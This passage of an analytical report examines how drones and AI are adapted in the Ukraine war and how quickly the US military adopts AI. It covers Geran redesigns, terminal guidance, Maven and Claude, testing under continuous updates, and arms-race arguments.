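Fibre-optic drones also show the limits of updates. Their signal travels through glass, so better jamming software can't stop it, and fitting an ordinary drone with a spool of cable takes new hardware. Molloy puts their usual range at 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, with later reports of 40 to 50. The cable lets them fly into basements and tunnels where a radio link would fail, but it adds weight, leaves less room for explosives, and can catch on trees. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) reported in October 2025 that Russia was putting fibre-optic links on cheaper drones to make long-range strikes at a larger scale.

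Russia's Geran attack drone is a more complicated case. It began as the Iranian Shahed, a cheap propeller-driven drone that flies hundreds of miles to a fixed target. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, by Bondar and Nicole Errera (September 2026), follows four years of changes to it. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Russia moved from satellite antennas with four elements to antennas with 16, which resist jamming from more directions. In November 2023, Ukrainians found a Geran with a mobile phone modem taped to its tail. By June 2025 almost all Gerans carried a standard modem, and by the end of that year it was mounted inside the body.

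Factories sent changes to the front quickly. Ukrainian forces shot down one Geran in October 2025 a week after workers installed its satellite receiver. The programme is therefore strong evidence for Clark's general view that organisations win by learning from combat. But as with Ukraine's naval drones, most of the changes were to hardware, such as antennas, radios, cameras, warheads and engines.

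Russia also reached a point where it could no longer upgrade the Geran one part at a time. A jet engine doubled its top speed, but the old Iranian airframe wasn't strong enough for it, so in 2026 Russia introduced two new airframes and reorganised its production lines around them. Guided bombs followed a similar pattern. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers attribute the bombs' improved accuracy to modernised satellite equipment.

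Repeated redesigns haven't made the Geran drone hard to stop. Ukraine's monthly interception rate rose from 77% in February 2024 to 97% that May, and an apparent Russian technical report blamed this on a flaw in a new antenna. Russia was using a better antenna layout by January 2025. Yet Molloy puts the interception rate at 92% for May 2026, after two more years of redesign. A Ukrainian air force official claimed in early 2026 that electronic warfare could still neutralise nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks.

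Russia has compensated by launching more drones. Zagorodnyuk writes that it has recently launched almost 1,000 long-range drones in a night. If Ukraine stops 92% of 1,000 drones, 80 get through. With 200 drones, Russia would have to bring the interception rate down to 60% to get the same number through. Building five times as many drones may be easier than lowering the interception rate that far through better design. Zoria reports President Zelenskyy's claim that, according to internal Russian documents, Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027.

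Pettyjohn found the same preference for quantity in 2023. Protecting commercial drones against jamming would have raised their price considerably, so both armies bought more of the cheap ones and accepted the losses. Russia had so many Orlan-10 surveillance drones that Ukrainian troops sometimes didn't bother to shoot them down.

Infantry also remains essential. Ryan reports that almost every Ukrainian brigade has one or two drone battalions but keeps three to five infantry battalions, because drones can't hold ground. He warns that much of the data on drones comes from drone units, which are always competing for resources. This is a reason for caution about the very high shares of casualties attributed to drones, which several of these sources repeat.

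### Terminal guidance

Software can also defeat jamming, which is the best reply to the fibre-optic example. Terminal guidance software keeps a drone heading for the target its pilot chose, even if the control link is lost. Jammers often protect only a few hundred metres around a valuable target, so a drone that locks on before the link drops can cross that distance by itself.

The most widely cited figures come from Bondar's 2025 study, which estimates from interviews that this kind of guidance raises the share of drones that successfully engage their target from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. Several people in Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct, but the study describes no trial, number of flights or comparison group. It counts an engagement as successful if the drone arrives within a "reasonable radius", so a successful drone will probably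 hit a tank but may miss the part that would destroy it.

The size of the benefit depends heavily on the baseline. Bondar describes a three- to fourfold improvement, though the midpoints of her ranges (15% and 75%) imply a fivefold one. Operators told her that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without the software, and a rate of 70–80% would be only 1.4 to 2.7 times as high as theirs. The software may therefore help mainly by making average pilots more effective, which is still very useful to an army short of experienced people.

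In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, out of nearly two million it built that year, so the estimates come from a time when the technology was rare. In June 2025, ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* still described only limited uses of AI in both sides' drones. Axe's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026), however, reports that terminal guidance spread widely on short-range FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range drones in 2026, and that the longer-range drones then began striking Russian supply convoys relentlessly.

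Wide use suggests that commanders find the software valuable, but it doesn't establish the hit rate. Newer figures are scarce and no more reliable. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* includes a Forbes headline with a claimed 80% hit rate and the statement that human pilots remain superior.

Terminal guidance requires new hardware as well as software. The drone needs a small onboard computer and sometimes a digital camera in place of an analogue one. Bondar's study describes one module that costs $50 to $100. Once a drone has the module, engineers can keep improving its software, for example by retraining it to recognise new decoys, which fits the idea of software-defined warfare well.

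### Networks under attack

Quitugua argues that a software-defined force could fail when it is needed most, because an enemy would jam or destroy satellites, interfere with radio signals and break into computer systems. Soldiers might then be unable to log in, since many security checks need a connection. Their targeting data would go out of date, and autonomous systems might become unreliable or dangerous. Connecting more equipment also gives an attacker more ways in, and more than 25% of the Pentagon's cyber jobs were unfilled when he wrote in July 2025.

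Events in Ukraine support him. In February 2026, according to Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine restricted Russia's use of Starlink, an American company's satellite internet service, which Russian pilots had been using to steer long-range drones in real time. Bondar cites Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's drone branch, who said that Ukrainian jamming also frequently interfered with Ukraine's own drones.

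But engineers can design systems to work while disconnected, as Quitugua recommends. He wants equipment to do its own computing, carry the data it needs from the start, and pass tests under jamming and cyberattack before the military buys it in quantity. Terminal guidance is a working example on a small scale. Russia links Geran drones in a network where each drone passes signals to its neighbours, so data can take another route if one drone is lost. This works only if enough drones are nearby, which is another advantage of large numbers.

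A drone without a link can still complete its mission using the software it already has, but it can't send back its recordings or receive an update, so the force stops adapting. In Ukraine this matters less than it might elsewhere, because workshops near the front can change drones by hand. A ship or an aircraft far out in the Pacific would have no such workshop nearby, so a long disruption could stop the update cycle altogether.

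### Does speed accumulate?

Clark and the sceptics agree that any single advantage is brief. They disagree about whether a force that keeps producing such advantages pulls further ahead or keeps losing its lead to imitation. If the gains from speed accumulated strongly, the side that learned faster at the start should have steadily widened its lead.

In Ukraine, the lead has changed hands. Pettyjohn judged that Ukraine was ahead in 2023. *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, found that Russia narrowed the gap in 2025 by copying Ukrainian advances and scaling them up, but that this progress brought no decisive breakthrough. Ryan's contacts thought Russia was slightly ahead by that October. Ukraine then retook 78 square miles in five days in February 2026, which Horowitz and his co-authors attribute largely to more and better drone operations.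 The Starlink restrictions came in the same month and may explain some of the gain.

This record favours the sceptics, at least when both sides are trying hard to learn. It doesn't show what happens to an army that adapts slowly throughout a war, the case that most worries Clark. The naval drone campaign suggests that such an army could lose a great deal before it catches up. Some gains also outlast the technique that produced them. Molloy reports that Ukrainian strikes between January and May 2026 left nearly 40% of Russia's primary oil refining capacity out of action, and damaged refineries need repairs even if Russia learns to stop later drones.

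The ability to learn may be the longest-lasting advantage. Ryan thinks Russia spent about three years learning "how to learn better" before the effort produced results. A three-year lead would be long enough to decide many wars, though it did not decide the war in Ukraine.

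## How fast armed forces can adopt AI, and what speed does to testing and rivalry

Russia learned to adapt while fighting a war. The United States is trying to speed up through official directives, with AI as its main tool. There is disagreement over whether this will work and how the hurry will affect testing and relations with China.

### Can a military adopt AI at software speed?

The Department of Defense's March 2025 memo *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality*, in which Hegseth called software-defined warfare a present reality, made the Software Acquisition Pathway the preferred route for all software development, including software for weapons. The pathway is a set of procurement rules designed for frequent releases. The memo also made two flexible kinds of contract the default and barred Pentagon offices from restricting their use beyond what the law requires.

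Hegseth went much further in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He ordered officials to deploy the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. Leading projects must report how quickly they deploy and update AI. One of them, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons within hours, which is close to the loop Clark and colleagues propose.

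The 30-day target seems hard to meet even for office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In June, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported that ChatGPT would join the portal within weeks. It arrived on 31 August, for unclassified work only. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) says the release followed months of security testing.

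A review that lasts for months defeats Hegseth's aim of stopping the Pentagon from relying on models that are months or years old. ChatGPT may be a slightly unfair example, though, because adding a new supplier probably takes more work than updating a model already in use.

### Eight barriers

In August the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a detailed account of why adoption is slow. Jake Steckler, a GovAI researcher and former Army aviation officer, writes that the Pentagon's bureaucracy can produce advanced weapons on 20-year timelines, but AI changes in cycles of weeks. He drew on his own service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities. His case study is autonomous drones, which he counts among the hardest kinds of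 AI to adopt. He sorts the obstacles into eight groups, a wider range than the three institutional barriers in the Hudson report, and considers how a total war with an equal opponent would affect each.

| Barrier | Example | Effect of a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models perform about 30% worse on small onboard computers than in the lab | Money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
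| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones after units began leaving the drones behind | Resistance at first, then change |
| Bureaucratic processes | Separate offices managed the Switchblade attack drone and its munition | Approvals would speed up |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone, the Global Hawk | Among the first barriers to fall |
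| Industrial challenges | American drone makers rely on Chinese batteries and rare earths | Output would grow, but some parts would still be missing and labour would still be expensive |
| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout uncrewed helicopter flew about a year after its contract, then took six more years to get clearance | Faster, but commanders would still want a minimum of safety and reliability |
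| Integration | In Ukraine, fitting new AI software to many kinds of drone takes hours of engineering work | Still very complex, however urgent the need |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Some steps would speed up, but people would still approve the use of force |

Steckler concludes that a total war would reduce most but not all of the barriers, and that by then it might be too late to build what was missing. He doesn't estimate how much delay each barrier causes, so readers can't tell from his list which one to tackle first. His conclusion is convincing, though, because Ukraine has fought for its survival for years and still depends on Chinese drone parts.

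The Pentagon's Replicator programme shows that speeding up one step may achieve little. Schmidt and Guertin report that it awarded contracts for new drone prototypes in as little as 110 days, compared with the 12 to 18 months that older processes typically took. But it had promised thousands of drones by August 2025 and, according to Steckler, had delivered only hundreds by then.

Faster procurement would not have helped much with the Shadow drone, because the people who knew it was failing had no good way to tell anyone who could act on it. Steckler served in a squadron that flew Shadows alongside Apaches, and the Army named the squadron its top aviation battalion of 2021, partly for its commitment to pairing the two. The Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing that it would end the Shadow programme.

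### What Maven shows about software alone

Command-centre software should spread faster than drones because it doesn't have to be built in a factory. The best-known example is Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on a single map, marks possible targets, and helps staff choose a weapon for each.

Steckler cites figures from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government. According to the official, staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven. Computer vision software, which identifies objects in images, raised this to 1,000, and adding Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, raised it to 5,000.

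CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the same gains as tenfold and then fivefold. Its source is an anonymous NGA official in *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Both sets of figures therefore probably come from this one official, whose agency helped run the programme. Neither account describes a trial or gives the number of targets that were correct.

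Processing more targets also doesn't necessarily mean striking more. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day, including more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. If the official's figures are right, computer vision alone could have supplied well over the daily average, so something else must have limited the number of strikes, perhaps aircraft, munitions or a shortage of worthwhile targets. The fivefold gain from the language model may have saved staff time without adding many strikes. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the pace of the opening strikes need not have been due to AI, although the US command for the region says AI has cut some tasks from days or hours to seconds.

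The best evidence that Maven saves work comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that relied on more than 2,000. The difference is very large, even if the exercises overstated how well the system performs.

Faster targeting did not win the war, however. Steckler writes that the bombing of Iran failed strategically, and compares it to Vietnam, where the number of bombs dropped was a poor measure of progress. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson warns against assuming that hitting many targets is enough, since wars meant to be short often become long. Target counts also leave out mistakes. An airstrike on a school in Minab killed more than 175 children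 and teachers and is now under formal investigation. Steckler mentions it when discussing oversight and does not attribute it to AI.

The Pentagon did not adopt Maven at software speed either. It began the project in 2017, and Manson told Hendrix that an early deployment in Somalia went badly. The software examined each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered and distracted the analysts, who soon stopped using it. The team sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the display. The software eventually spotted a person hiding in bushes whom nobody had noticed, but Manson says it remained unreliable for years afterwards.

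Adding a language model to the finished platform was much quicker. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and by March 2026 the military was using the model in the war with Iran.

The Pentagon then had to remove Claude. CSIS reports that Anthropic refused to drop contract terms restricting its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said that other models would take a lot of work to integrate into classified systems. By September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Six months is fast for a military programme but about six times the Pentagon's target for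 adopting a new model. So a military can change AI software in months once it has a working platform, secure networks and trained staff, but Maven took most of a decade to get those.

### Why continuous updates strain testing

Test and evaluation is how militaries check whether a system works and is safe enough to field. American law requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions. Traditionally, engineers settle on a design, testers try it on a range, and officials use the results to decide whether to field it. The results apply to the version tested, and every later update makes them a little less reliable because a change that fixes one fault can cause another.

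Connections between systems make this much harder. Ten systems that all exchange data form 45 pairs to test. If every system gets a weekly update and testers check each one against the other nine, they have 90 checks to run every week. If crews also load the updates at different times, each system may have either its old or its new version, which gives 1,024 (2^10) possible combinations, too many to test on a range. Schmidt and Guertin report that Project Overmatch, a US Navy networking programme, sent out a new capability quickly over the air, but that checking it worked with everything else was slow and complicated.

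AI models add a further difficulty because retraining can change their behaviour in ways no one intended. Steckler describes how developers trained self-driving cars on crash data, and the cars learned to swerve so sharply that they crashed more often. A test of only the skill the developers wanted to improve might have missed this.

Schmidt and Guertin propose keeping the fast updates and rebuilding the testing around them:

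- The Pentagon would link its test ranges and laboratories to detailed simulations, and check the simulations against data from real operations.
- Every change to the code would automatically trigger tests for new faults and security holes. Where possible, a few users would try an update first, in a form that engineers could quickly withdraw.
- AI would generate test cases, imitate enemy jamming or hacking, and search the results for anomalies, while people reviewed what it found.
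- The Pentagon would hire and train testers who understand code and AI as well as military operations.
- An independent office would keep the authority to report bad results without pressure from the programme under test.

The proposals are sensible, but good simulations take a long time to build. The Pentagon abandoned its first attempt at a combat simulation for the F-35 and started again. The second version worked well, but by the time it was ready, factories had built more than 1,000 of the aircraft, and fixing the faults it helped reveal cost more than it would have earlier. Schmidt and Guertin also consider automated testing tools too immature to replace experienced testers. They rely partly on a source from 2022, so they may underestimate what AI can now do, but AI still couldn't predict how a system behaves under jamming that nobody has measured.

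### Should the Pentagon cut reviews?

The Department of War lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with slow contracting and security approvals. Hegseth writes that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as intended.

There is a serious case for adopting new military technology quickly. During the Iraq and Afghanistan wars, troops urgently asked for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, and Steckler writes that delays of several years led to hundreds of deaths. Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if a new system fails, his unit simply stops using it. That is a reasonable way to test a cheap drone, since the unit loses little when one fails.

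Steckler thinks more complex systems need proper testing, because soldiers who don't trust their equipment either refuse to use it or risk their lives by relying on it. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production during the Second World War before testing was complete, and lost more B-29s to engine problems than to enemy fire. More recently, the Switchblade drone had only limited early testing and performed poorly against Russian jamming. Yet in May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74% to its testing office's staff and 80% to the office's budget. According to Schmidt and Guertin, Pentagon leaders argue that a smaller workforce will have to innovate. Schmidt and Guertin once directed the office, so they have some stake in its survival.

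There is less evidence that weak testing slows adoption than that it causes failures. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis, a US warship's captain put off installing an AI-based software update, unsure about using it in combat. Steckler heard this from a defence official and attributes the captain's doubts to a lack of doctrine and training, so more testing alone might not have changed the captain's mind. The large number of people on GenAI.mil also suggests that staff will readily use new AI when mistakes do little harm.

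How much testing an update needs should depend mainly on what happens if it fails. A month may be plenty of time to test a model that drafts emails but far too little for one that helps to select targets, yet the 30-day target applies equally to both.

### Does speed feed an arms race?

Critics of rapid adoption argue that when an advantage lasts only weeks, every delay looks dangerous, so governments field systems before testing them fully. Rivals can't see what the new software does, they say, so they assume the worst and hurry as well. The evidence is much stronger for the early steps of this argument than for the later ones.

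American leaders see delay as dangerous. The Department of War describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future, refers to an "AI arms race" and concludes that "speed wins". As in the earlier calculation of how long a force has a working edge, only speed relative to the enemy matters, so a side is worse off if it doesn't speed up when the enemy does.

There is also good evidence that this pressure favours fielding over testing. Besides calling tests blockers, Hegseth told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. Schmidt and Guertin report that programme offices and contractors sometimes accept a greater chance of failure in combat to meet a budget or deadline. Rivalry isn't the only cause, though. The Pentagon cut its civilian workforce by roughly 8% in 2025, so the testing office might have lost staff anyway.

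The idea that outsiders can't count or verify capability held in code is an inference from how software works. A satellite can photograph ships and missile silos, but not the software they run. If new code can turn a reconnaissance drone into a jammer, an inspector who counts the drones learns little about what they will do next month. The uncertainty has limits, because range, payload and numbers still depend on hardware that others can often observe.

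The claim that hidden software makes rivals hurry is also an inference. Manson gives it some indirect support in Bateman and Manson, where she describes a fear in Washington that whoever lacks AI will lose. But she adds that American military documents discussed AI before Chinese ones did, and she suspects that advocates partly invented the Chinese threat to justify their own programmes. If she is right, people who want new weapons can create this fear even without hidden software.

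Showing that countries are racing each other requires evidence from more than one of them, and most of this evidence is American. Steckler cites reports that China trains soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. This suggests that China is preparing for American military AI, but not that it is testing its own systems less. He also warns of a "race to the bottom" if commanders hand too many decisions to machines, which could make fights easier to start and harder to contain. This is a prediction, and he makes an exception for some defensive tasks, such as intercepting a missile aimed at a city, where full autonomy could save lives.

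Slow institutions may limit how fast armed forces can race to adopt AI. The Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test, and an organisation that slow can't race very fast, whatever its leaders write. But a defense secretary can shrink a testing office or loosen the rules on using force with a memo, and can't produce batteries or train thousands of drone crews that way. If leaders remove the barriers that are easiest to remove, they could lose many of the safety checks and still be slow.

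The CNAS article *To Compete with China on Military AI, U.S. Should Set the Standards* is more hopeful, arguing that shared standards can be a competitive asset. An agreement requiring countries to inspect each other's code would be very hard to enforce. Common testing rules would be easier, and allies would have a practical reason to adopt them because their systems have to work together. The United States can also test its own AI properly without China's consent, which would give its soldiers more reliable equipment.
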